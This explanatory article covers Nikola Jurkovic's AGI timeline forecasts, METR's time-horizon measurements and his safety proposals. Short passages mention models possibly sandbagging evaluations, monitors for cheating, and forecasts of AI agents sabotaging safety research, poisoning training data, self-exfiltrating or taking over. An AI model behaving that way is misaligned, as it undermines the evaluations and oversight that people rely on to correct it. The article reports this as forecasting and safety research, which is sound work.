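# Nikola Jurkovic on short AGI timelines, safety plans and AI task time horizons

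## Who is Nikola Jurkovic, and what does the METR paper he co-wrote measure?

Nikola Jurkovic is an AI safety researcher at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do and what risks they pose. As a student he helped run Harvard's AI safety student group (first called HAIST, later AISST), and he has since written advice for people who run such groups. METR's page *Nikola Jurkovic* lists a Harvard degree in Artificial Intelligence and Society and describes his work as evaluations, threat modelling (working out how an AI system could do serious harm) and forecasting. He also posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two forums where people discuss AI risk.

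Most of those posts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Jurkovic means an AI system able to perform 95% of the remote labour that existed in 2022. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and takeoff is the period when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A forecaster's median timeline for an event is the date by which they give it a 50% chance of having happened. Forecasts of short timelines usually rely on AI research automation, in which AI systems do the research and engineering needed to build better AI systems. The remedies discussed include pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems of the day) without stopping it, and a pause, which means a halt by one company, one country or all countries.

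Any forecast of AGI needs a measure of how fast AI is improving, and ordinary benchmarks are bad at providing one. Older models all score zero on a test hard enough to stretch a current model, which in turn gets full marks on any test the older ones could partly pass. Jurkovic and 25 co-authors tried to get round this problem by measuring tasks in human working time. Their paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), was first released by METR in March 2025 without the word "Software" in its title. It proposed a measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%. The doubling time is the calendar time in which the best time horizon doubles.

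A two-hour horizon means that the AI has an even chance of completing a job that would take a skilled person two hours. People often misread the number as how long the AI works, but the AI may finish in minutes.

### From tasks to a time horizon

The 2025 paper used 170 tasks from three sets. The shortest 66, called SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), take a person between one and 30 seconds. One example is choosing which of four files most likely contains a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take a person from one minute to 30 hours. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a trading program run about 30 times faster takes eight hours. The last seven, from RE-Bench, are machine learning research problems of eight hours each, such as repairing a language model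 with scrambled embeddings (the numbers that represent words inside it). METR wrote the SWAA tasks because GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail nearly all longer tasks, and without SWAA it could not have extended the trend back before 2023.

METR collected over 800 human attempts at the tasks, or "baselines", totalling 2,529 hours. For HCAST and RE-Bench it hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, recorded their screens, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. Its own employees did the SWAA tasks in a web app precise enough to time a two-second decision. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, except for 21 HCAST tasks whose length the researchers had to estimate. On the RE-Bench tasks, however, everyone got eight hours, and the average human score became the pass mark.

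METR dropped the failed attempts because many contractors failed for reasons that have little to do with difficulty, such as giving up early to move on to a better-paying task. On the longest tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Those successes probably came disproportionately from fast workers, so the official lengths of these tasks are probably too short. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the error would make AI models look worse than they are.

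According to the paper's contribution statement, Jurkovic worked on this human side of the project, baselining SWAA and RE-Bench tasks and testing RE-Bench tasks. His share of the large project was modest. Thomas Kwa wrote most of the analysis code, and Ben West and Lawrence Chan led the work.

His interest in human baselines predates the paper. In a LessWrong comment from no later than May 2024, nikola wished that someone would find out how well humans do on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. He estimated that it would cost $20,000 to pay engineers $100 an hour to attempt about 200 problems, a tenth of the benchmark, with an hour for each. He thought SWE-bench was probably the closest thing to a measure of how good language models were at AI research engineering, so a human baseline would help to forecast when AI matches human engineers. METR later ran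 a much smaller test, in which contractors tried four problems that SWE-bench's annotators had marked as taking under 15 minutes to fix. They took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

After collecting the human times, METR tested 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025, plus four slightly behind the frontier, running each model about eight times on each task. A language model by itself only produces text, so METR ran each one inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model its instructions, executes the Python or shell commands it writes, feeds back the output, and repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget. METR counted each run as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a sliding score, the passing threshold was roughly what a competent human achieves.

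The last step is a curve fit. For each model METR fits

p(success) = σ( β (log h − log t) )

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. METR knows t and solves for h and β. If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, which is why h deserves the name of 50% horizon.

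For example, consider a model with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6, using base-2 logs so that one unit is one doubling of task length. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the model succeeds with probability σ(0.6 × −2) = σ(−1.2), or about 23%. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter, so the probability is about 77%. The 80% horizon comes from solving σ(x) = 0.8, which gives x = 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings shorter than an hour, or about 12 minutes. For 95% reliability, the task has to be about two minutes long. This "one-hour" model is therefore dependable only on very short tasks. Real models are similar, as Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. They did not try to measure 95% horizons, since that would take a very large set of tasks with almost no errors in the labels.

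The formula resembles those used in item response theory, which exam boards use to rate questions and candidates together. Exam boards work out a question's difficulty from who gets it right, whereas METR assumes that a task's difficulty is the logarithm of the time a human takes to do it. This assumption makes the result easy to interpret, but it could be wrong.

### What the 2025 paper found

These results are old now, but the later arguments start from them. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model when the paper first came out, had a horizon of about an hour, and a later revision added OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. A straight line fits the logarithm of the horizon against release date well, giving a doubling time of 207 days, or roughly seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. o3 was above the line by more than chance would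 easily explain. Jurkovic and his co-authors noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024 and early 2025, but they did not rely on this because only seven frontier models were released in that period.

The models improved partly by getting better at trying something else when an action failed. The researchers read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and attributed 12 of the failures to repeating an action that had already failed. They found two such failures among 32 failed runs by o1, a model about a year newer.

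Kwa and colleagues then extended the trend line to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Using only the faster recent trend, they estimated 2027. Jurkovic has also made his own extrapolations from time horizons.

This sort of forecast depends much more on how fast the time horizon grows than on its current length. The paper's example uses o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the forecast date for month-long tasks would be 0.6 years later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years. An AGI that could do any task a human expert can do, of whatever length, would have an infinite horizon. If AGI does arrive, the curve must therefore bend upwards at some point before it, because a straight line on a log scale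 never reaches infinity.

### Limits of the measurement, and METR's replies

The tasks are overwhelmingly software and machine learning. Kwa and colleagues expect different horizons in law or research mathematics, and they limit their forecast to software tasks. They repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, and found exponential growth there too, with a doubling time of around 70 days. That growth probably looks faster than it was because annotators greatly underestimated how long the easy problems take, as contractors' times showed, which lowers the measured horizons of the weaker, older models.

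Every task also has an automatic scorer, which real work rarely has. METR responded by rating its longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes by itself or whether a mistake is irreversible. Each extra point of messiness lowered the models' success rates by about eight percentage points, but the models improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks. On tasks under an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. This is decent evidence, but it covers a limited range of messiness. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The ratings therefore provide little evidence about the kind of work that automating AI research would require.

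Another difficulty is that the contractors were new to each task. METR took some real issues from one of its own code repositories and timed both contractors and the people who maintain the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Writing simple comments across ten Python files, for example, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. No model managed it in 30 tries. Model performance on the issues matched what the contractors' times would predict but fell short of what the maintainers' times would predict. METR concludes that a time horizon corresponds to the labour of a capable newcomer. Most of an employer's staff are not newcomers, which matters when judging what an AI can replace.

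The original set was also short of long tasks. It had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for six of them. A critical LessWrong post, *How to game the METR plot*, pointed out that only 14 tasks lay in the range of lengths that then determined a leading model's score, so one or two extra successes would raise the horizon noticeably. The post added that most of these were cybersecurity contests and machine learning jobs, which AI companies train on. METR did not really dispute the shortage and began adding tasks.

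### Longer tasks and wider error bars in 2026

In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated 14 models. Some of the results, in minutes with 95% intervals:

| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
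| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Counting the 110 minutes in the revised paper, o3 has had three different horizon estimates, so any one of them is uncertain. The trend changed too. Older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The models themselves hadn't changed, and METR attributed the shift to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks. It also disclosed that humans had done only five of the 31 long tasks, and that the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

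Within weeks the models had caught up with the new task set. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January she had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March that looked much too cautious to her. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally either. When a model passes nearly every task, the data can rule out a low horizon but hardly constrain a high one, so the upper end of the interval becomes very high. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing a report in The Decoder, then put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". Only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

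With so little data at the top of the range, small decisions in the analysis affect the results. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but barely changed those of older models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* also raises the possibility that capable models hold back on some evaluations, and describes work on automated monitors to catch cheating.

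In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, outside researchers Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested METR's statistical assumption that task difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they found that the assumption holds except between about two and 30 minutes, where difficulty for AI is nearly flat. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are a factor of ten. Part of the reason may be that, in METR's own recordings of tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The flat stretch makes progress look too quick for models whose horizons were passing through it, roughly the GPT-4 generation, but current frontier models are far beyond that range.

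ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the human times, which METR treats as exact. Counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, and METR had predicted an increase. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which supports the method because forecasts depend mostly on the slope. However, stronger contractors may have received the harder tasks, which could distort the slope, and nobody outside METR has the data to check.

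METR responded to the saturated task set on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Jurkovic is one of its eleven authors. The update assesses how good publicly available models are at the things that would speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published two weeks earlier, covered the same subject inside one company. The update still measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, but it adds tasks that would take people far longer than anything in the old set, and open-ended tasks that call for judgement.

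The exponential trend has held on the long tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about one human work week and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon would reach the 167-hour month after about two doublings, or a little over seven months at that pace. That would be in 2027, which matches the 2025 paper's date for its fast trend and is well ahead of its central estimate of mid-2029.

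Models did worse on the judgement tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to grade. The researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On evaluation design, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 rate as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" it a year ago, so the bar is presumably lower than "useful". But a handful of expert grades is too few to show a trend, and Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

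Data from inside the AI companies support this. OpenAI reported that same week that its models do less well on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original set. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, METR-style horizons are 33 times longer than the ones OpenAI observes internally and 41 times longer than Google's. Ramez Naam compared the companies' data with horizons that other people had extrapolated from general benchmark scores, not with METR's own measurements, so the ratios include any error in that conversion. If the companies count time as their own engineers would spend it, a good part of the gap may also come from the difference between the time newcomers and insiders take, which was 5 to 18 times in METR's own repository. Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much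 more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026, which a fixed discount for context cannot explain.

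## When does Jurkovic expect AGI, and how have his forecasts held up?

Jurkovic's median forecast for AGI is around the end of 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI development. He gave the same date in December 2024, but for nine months of 2026 his median was around the end of 2029.

| Date of forecast | AGI | Superintelligence | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | End of 2027 | Mid-2029 | None stated; the superintelligence date allows for treaties, pauses, sabotage and war |
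| 12 February 2026 | End of 2029 | – | None stated |
| November 2026 | Around the end of 2027 | Perhaps early 2028 | No deliberate slowdown |

The 2024 date comes from *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, which Jurkovic posted on the EA Forum on 22 December 2024. He had led several small workshops on the subject, and the post combines the thoughts of about 50 participants with his own. It assumes the 2027 median without arguing for it, describes a scenario, and discusses what to do about it. OpenAI had announced o3 a few days earlier, but Jurkovic wrote that this had not changed his view much, since his timelines were already short.

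In a footnote, Jurkovic says he expects AI to meet "basically every definition of AGI" soon after it automates AI research, barring coordinated slowdowns or catastrophes. So he worries little about the exact definition, and his AGI dates, including those in later forecasts, are in effect guesses at when AI can take over AI research, plus a short delay.

When a reader asked about superintelligence, Jurkovic put his median around the middle of 2029, mainly because a treaty, a pause, sabotage or a war might get in the way. That forecast accounts for interruptions, but his early-2028 date from November 2026 leaves out deliberate slowdowns, so the difference between the two dates overstates how far he has changed his mind. The same may be true of AGI, because his November date is conditional and his February date is not. The condition matters because, in a quick take on what he calls "crunch time",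 which he dates from late 2026, he gives a sane global agreement on AI development a probability of over 20%. He gives over 50% to companies racing ahead and starting a loop of AI self-improvement within three years.

Vasco Grilo, another forum user, offered to bet Jurkovic that superintelligence would not arrive before the end of 2027, then moved the deadline to mid-2029, Jurkovic's own median. Jurkovic declined "for now". He was unsure whether anyone would be alive after superintelligence, whether money and property rights would still mean anything, and whether people would honour agreements. He also thought that people in AI safety should avoid debt because it can keep them from holding a security clearance. Grilo then proposed a deadline at the end of 2029 and a stake of $10,000 in January 2025 dollars, and offered to move the date later to compensate for the risk that Jurkovic would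 win but be dead. That would not address the risk that the winnings might be worthless after superintelligence, so Jurkovic's refusal is weak evidence of how confident he was.

### The predictions for 2025

*Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* describes a scenario in which, by the end of June 2025, AI scores around 85% on SWE-bench and about 1.1 on RE-Bench with the same budget as a human. That RE-Bench score beats the 70th percentile of people given eight hours. By the end of 2025, AI assistants competently do most two-hour software tasks in real workplaces, and staff at AI companies ask an assistant first for small code changes or data analysis. Jurkovic warned at the time that reaching these benchmark scores would not be strong evidence for three-year timelines, because benchmark results differ so much from real-world effects.

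He later reviewed the predictions and thought they had held up "pretty well". In a comment under *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, he said he had overestimated public attention to AI and scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. He had slightly overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and on OSWorld, which tests whether an AI can operate ordinary computer programs. He thought AI had reached all the "preparedness" categories in his forecast, presumably the danger levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The misses he lists are all overestimates and sound small, though this is his own assessment.

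Time horizons provide a check on the prediction about two-hour tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025 with a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, according to *The Autonomous Frontier*, and METR put its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. A curve through those two points gives a success rate of about 63% on two-hour tasks. That is most of them, but few employers would call that rate competent, and the tasks were tidier than real work.

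### The December 2025 extrapolation

In December 2025 Jurkovic started from Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and assumed that it would double every four months, which means growing eightfold each year. At that rate, the horizon would reach 38.5 hours, or roughly 40, by the end of 2026 and about 320 hours by the end of 2027.

The first figure was very close. GPT-6 Astra reached a horizon of about one human work week before the end of the year. Some of this accuracy is luck, since the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and eightfold growth from the two ends of that range would have given 15 to 163 hours. But Jurkovic's assumed doubling time, which matters more for a forecast, also looks good and, if anything, slightly cautious. At the recently reported doubling time of 3.6 months, a 40-hour horizon at the end of 2026 would grow to about 400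 hours by the end of 2027.

Even an AI with a 320-hour horizon would have only a 50% chance of completing a software project that takes a person eight working weeks, and that project would need a clear specification and an automatic scorer. This is well short of being able to do 95% of remote labour. Jurkovic evidently didn't equate such a horizon with AGI either, because within about two months of making the extrapolation he moved his median AGI forecast later, to the end of 2029.

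He explained the change in a note at the top of *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, dated 12 February 2026. His numbers for 2025 had been "a bit too bullish", and the gains that did arrive had less effect than he expected on the pace of AI progress and on adoption. He had warned about this gap between benchmarks and real-world effects in 2024. He lengthened his timeline even though METR had just released Time Horizon 1.1, which showed a faster trend than before in the best-known measure of AI progress. This was defensible because his forecast depended on whether better scores were speeding up AI research, and he saw little sign of that at the time.

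### The predictions for 2026

In the scenario, AI agents competently do coding tasks that take several days by the end of 2026. This is about right for well-specified tasks, since GPT-6 Astra has a work-week time horizon. It holds up less well for unsupervised work, because about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026).

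The scenario also describes employees at AI companies as "thoroughly freaked out" and expecting AGI within two years. There is no survey of their mood to check this against, but the head of at least one AI company was worried. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September urging the industry to improve its models more slowly.

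Jurkovic's worst miss was his forecast that the US government would lock down the AI companies in late 2026, with oversight "bordering on nationalization", and that progress would continue at a similar pace because of a race with other nuclear powers. With less than a month of the year left, nothing like this has happened. Chan and Huamani describe an administration that has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and Anthropic spent the autumn preparing to sell its shares to the public. The government has, however, intervened in the release of particular models. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare discusses the resulting arrangement in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Jurkovic was right that the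 government would come to treat frontier models as a security matter, but control over model releases falls far short of the near-nationalization he predicted.

In the scenario's next and biggest step, AI agents make up most of a leading company's workforce, weighted by quality, from the start of 2027. The company's leaders spend their time allocating millions of agents, and human employees mainly answer questions from agents that get stuck. AGI follows by the end of 2027, and by the end of 2028 humans can no longer contribute to the technical research. Companies are some way from this. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes handing over a growing share of AI development to AI systems, but writes of AI that designs its own successor without help: "We are not there yet".

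### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 17 November 2026 Jurkovic added another note to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, moving his median back to around the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. His main reason was the assessment of Anthropic that METR, his employer, had published on 5 November. The assessment was published under METR's name, and the citation does not identify him as an author.

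METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay it.

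To measure progress, they used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was "around twice" the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

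Reasonable changes to the analysis produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this figure is lower because Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, or because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low. In the second case, the company started from a higher point than those scores show, so part of the doubling is not real.

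METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute is not the cause, though METR thinks factors other than AI played a larger part in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

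Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Jurkovic treats the assessment as his main evidence, so he and his readers largely have to trust his colleagues' judgement.

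The assessment was partly critical of Anthropic, which is some reason to trust it. In a companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, and METR concluded that the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration.

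The 80% figure has already drawn a serious objection. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. This is separate from the compute that trains the final model, which METR ruled out as a cause. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

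software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

where labour includes work by AI. Doubling progress through labour alone would take 3.5 times as much labour. If research compute grows in step with labour, doubling both is enough, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a log scale. Applying that to METR's 80% leaves 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. One could reply that AI still caused the extra spending. But someone has to pay for chips and install them, so a loop that needs more of them at every turn will probably accelerate more slowly than one that runs on AI labour alone.

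### The comparison with AI 2027

Jurkovic uses *AI 2027* to get from the assessment to a date. This detailed scenario from April 2025 describes AI companies automating their own research and then building superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain its timing in *Takeoff Forecast* (2025). In the scenario, AI becomes a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, able to do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading company does, much faster and more cheaply. They estimate a median of about one year from then to superintelligence, with wide uncertainty.

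Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, compared this scenario with METR's findings and concluded that its characters reach today's level of AI-driven speed-up around March 2027. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, infers that real progress in AI research ability is ahead of a scenario that was already "extremely bullish". If the real world is four or five months ahead and takes a year from there to reach superintelligence, as in the scenario, superintelligence arrives in late 2027. Jurkovic's own median is a little later, in early 2028. He considers the assessment substantial evidence for superintelligence within two years, even allowing for possible errors in it and uncertainty about takeoff.

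The scenario and the real world match on only one number, which is the weak point of the comparison. In the scenario's March 2027, the speed-up comes with a superhuman coder. Anthropic has no such system. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Perhaps companies have got the same speed-up from weaker AI, in which case further speed-up is still to come. Or perhaps the numbers measure different things, since the scenario's figure is how much faster AI makes algorithmic research, while METR measured benchmark scores. It isn't safe to start counting the year from superhuman coder to superintelligence until a superhuman coder exists.

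### From faster benchmarks to AGI

Jurkovic was cautious in February because, he said, AI was having less effect than he expected on both the pace of AI progress and adoption. METR has now measured a faster pace at one company, which is a good reason to update. But its assessment doesn't address adoption. It covers well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and much remote labour can't be graded this way.

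A reader of the 2024 post doubted the connection in the other direction. The reader accepted that AI might do 95% of remote jobs by the end of 2029 but didn't think this would automate research, because models at the time still made regular mistakes on complex low-level code and large simulations. That was an impression from personal use, and models have improved since. Still, Jurkovic assumes in his footnote that research automation and every other kind of AGI will arrive almost together, and people can dispute that assumption in either direction.

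Growth in time horizons could also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and that they can't keep doing so once it takes up a sizeable fraction of their computing budget. Growth hasn't slowed so far, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year. But the argument remains sound for 2027, and Jurkovic's forecast depends on the trend holding that year.

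Evidence from Google DeepMind is less clear. In October 2026, the company reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt, its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). A measured index is stronger evidence than an interview, and METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers also suggests that Anthropic's doubling is not typical of the industry.

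Many people besides Jurkovic changed their minds. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the views of many sceptics as well as new forecasts from people who reconsidered after the METR assessment. For example, Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. These people were largely reacting to the same document, so their agreement that things are moving faster is weaker evidence than it might seem.

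### Forecasts that will resolve sooner

Jurkovic has also put numbers on the danger. In a Thanksgiving letter to his family, which Faisal (2026), in *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*, reported, he gives roughly even odds that AI destroys or disempowers humanity before the end of 2030 without a substantial deliberate slowdown. If he is right, nobody will be around to give him credit. His quick forecasts for events before 1 July 2027 are easier to score. Jurkovic gives these probabilities, among others:

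- 60% for the most expensive cyberattack in history, worse than the $10 billion of damage from the NotPetya malware, and 10% for one ten times as costly as NotPetya.
- 50% for another incident like the one at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a real company loses days of work defending itself against AI agents.
- 30% for someone catching AI agents substantially sabotaging safety research at an AI company, or trying to prepare a takeover, for example by poisoning another model's training data.
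- 25% for public reports that a near-frontier AI has copied itself out of its developer's control without a human telling it to.

If Jurkovic is well calibrated, one or two of the four main events should happen. He notes that they are correlated, since several could easily happen if agents behave badly, but he is happy for people to score each one separately. Some of the events could also happen without being counted, because companies don't always notice or disclose what their agents have done.

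## What does he think companies and governments must have in place before AGI?

When Jurkovic wrote *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* in December 2024, he thought humanity lacked at least four things it needed to survive AGI: a plan for takeoff, cybersecurity that can withstand attacks by states, a way through the international tension that AGI will cause, and a well-run nationalisation of the AI companies.

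He wanted a takeoff plan because AI agents take over most of the research partway through his scenario. The priority before that handover is to quickly find safe ways to delegate research to them, and he thought the companies had no vision for doing this. No company had said publicly which research its AI workers would do by default. He wrote that the project may be doomed if the person who sets the agents' initial direction is confused about AI safety, even though the agents start out meaning well. The companies also hadn't committed a share of their computing power to safety. Their safety frameworks, the policies they publish on handling dangerous models, were vague about SL-4 and SL-5, the top two levels on a five-level scale of security against theft, which left room to cut corners during takeoff. He also thought the science of control, meaning how to hand work to AI agents safely or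 tell that it isn't safe, was very underdeveloped.

To show why a compute commitment matters, Jurkovic compares a company that uses 0.1% of its compute for safety with one that uses 25%. He says the difference might matter a lot to whether the safety work succeeds. Once AI agents do the research, compute limits the number of researchers as well as their experiments. A company able to run a million agents would have 1,000 working on safety at 0.1% and 250,000 at 25%. The larger share wouldn't make safety research 250 times as fast, because some steps have to wait for others and someone has to check the results. But human staff can't make up for a low share once they have little left to contribute. He doesn't forecast either percentage or say that 25% would be enough.

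He wants cybersecurity that withstands states because a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, which a thief can copy. If bad actors can steal the weights of very advanced systems, they can misuse them, and less careful groups can build advanced AI of their own. Theft still looks like a problem two years later. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thinks that if a US company soon trains an AI able to replace its human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe the weights too (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

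Jurkovic put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at around 15%, mostly because of the tensions he expected during takeoff. AGI could upset the military balance and perhaps give one country a decisive advantage. He points out that some of the Cold War's close calls, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, followed much smaller shifts in the strategic balance, and says the question is whether officials will realise how much bigger the stakes are. This is the least developed item on his list, as he gives no calculation for the 15% and no proposal for lowering it. It also isn't clear that understanding the stakes would make officials more cautious, because a government that believes its rival is a year from permanent dominance has more reason to attack than one that expects little from AI.

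Jurkovic expected the government to nationalise AGI development and worried about how it would do so. If it steps in after AGI, the confusion and rapid change inside the project may lead to bad decisions. He expected strong political will to lock down the companies in 2025 or 2026, and thought that without a plan ready, people with no relevant expertise would write one in a hurry. He also thought officials would appoint the wrong leaders unless they already knew of the right experts. A takeover might also push out the safety experts, leaving the project without the skills to make its models safe. Whether they stayed would depend largely on how sympathetic the leadership and the capabilities researchers were to safety, so he wanted people to build a shared understanding of the risks beforehand. Nationalisation hasn't happened, but his advice to have a plan ready applies to any sudden intervention.

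### The argument for a pause within a year

Pausing was already in the 2024 post as one preparation among several. Jurkovic wanted systems for pausing, and for persuading others to pause, in case nobody could make an adequate safety case (a reasoned argument that a system is safe enough). He expected this to get harder as the race heated up. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, posted on 13 November 2026, Jurkovic makes slowing down the main goal. The argument goes roughly like this:

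1. Without a deliberate slowdown, AI will dramatically automate and accelerate AI research in 2027, with superintelligence perhaps in early 2028.
2. The leading company may fail to solve alignment (getting an AI's goals to be what its developers intend) while this is happening.
3. In a substantial share of the cases where it fails, avoiding catastrophe takes aggressive pacing or a pause within 6 to 12 months.
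4. So the most promising work for nontechnical people, and plausibly for many technical people, is work that could bring about such a slowdown in that time.

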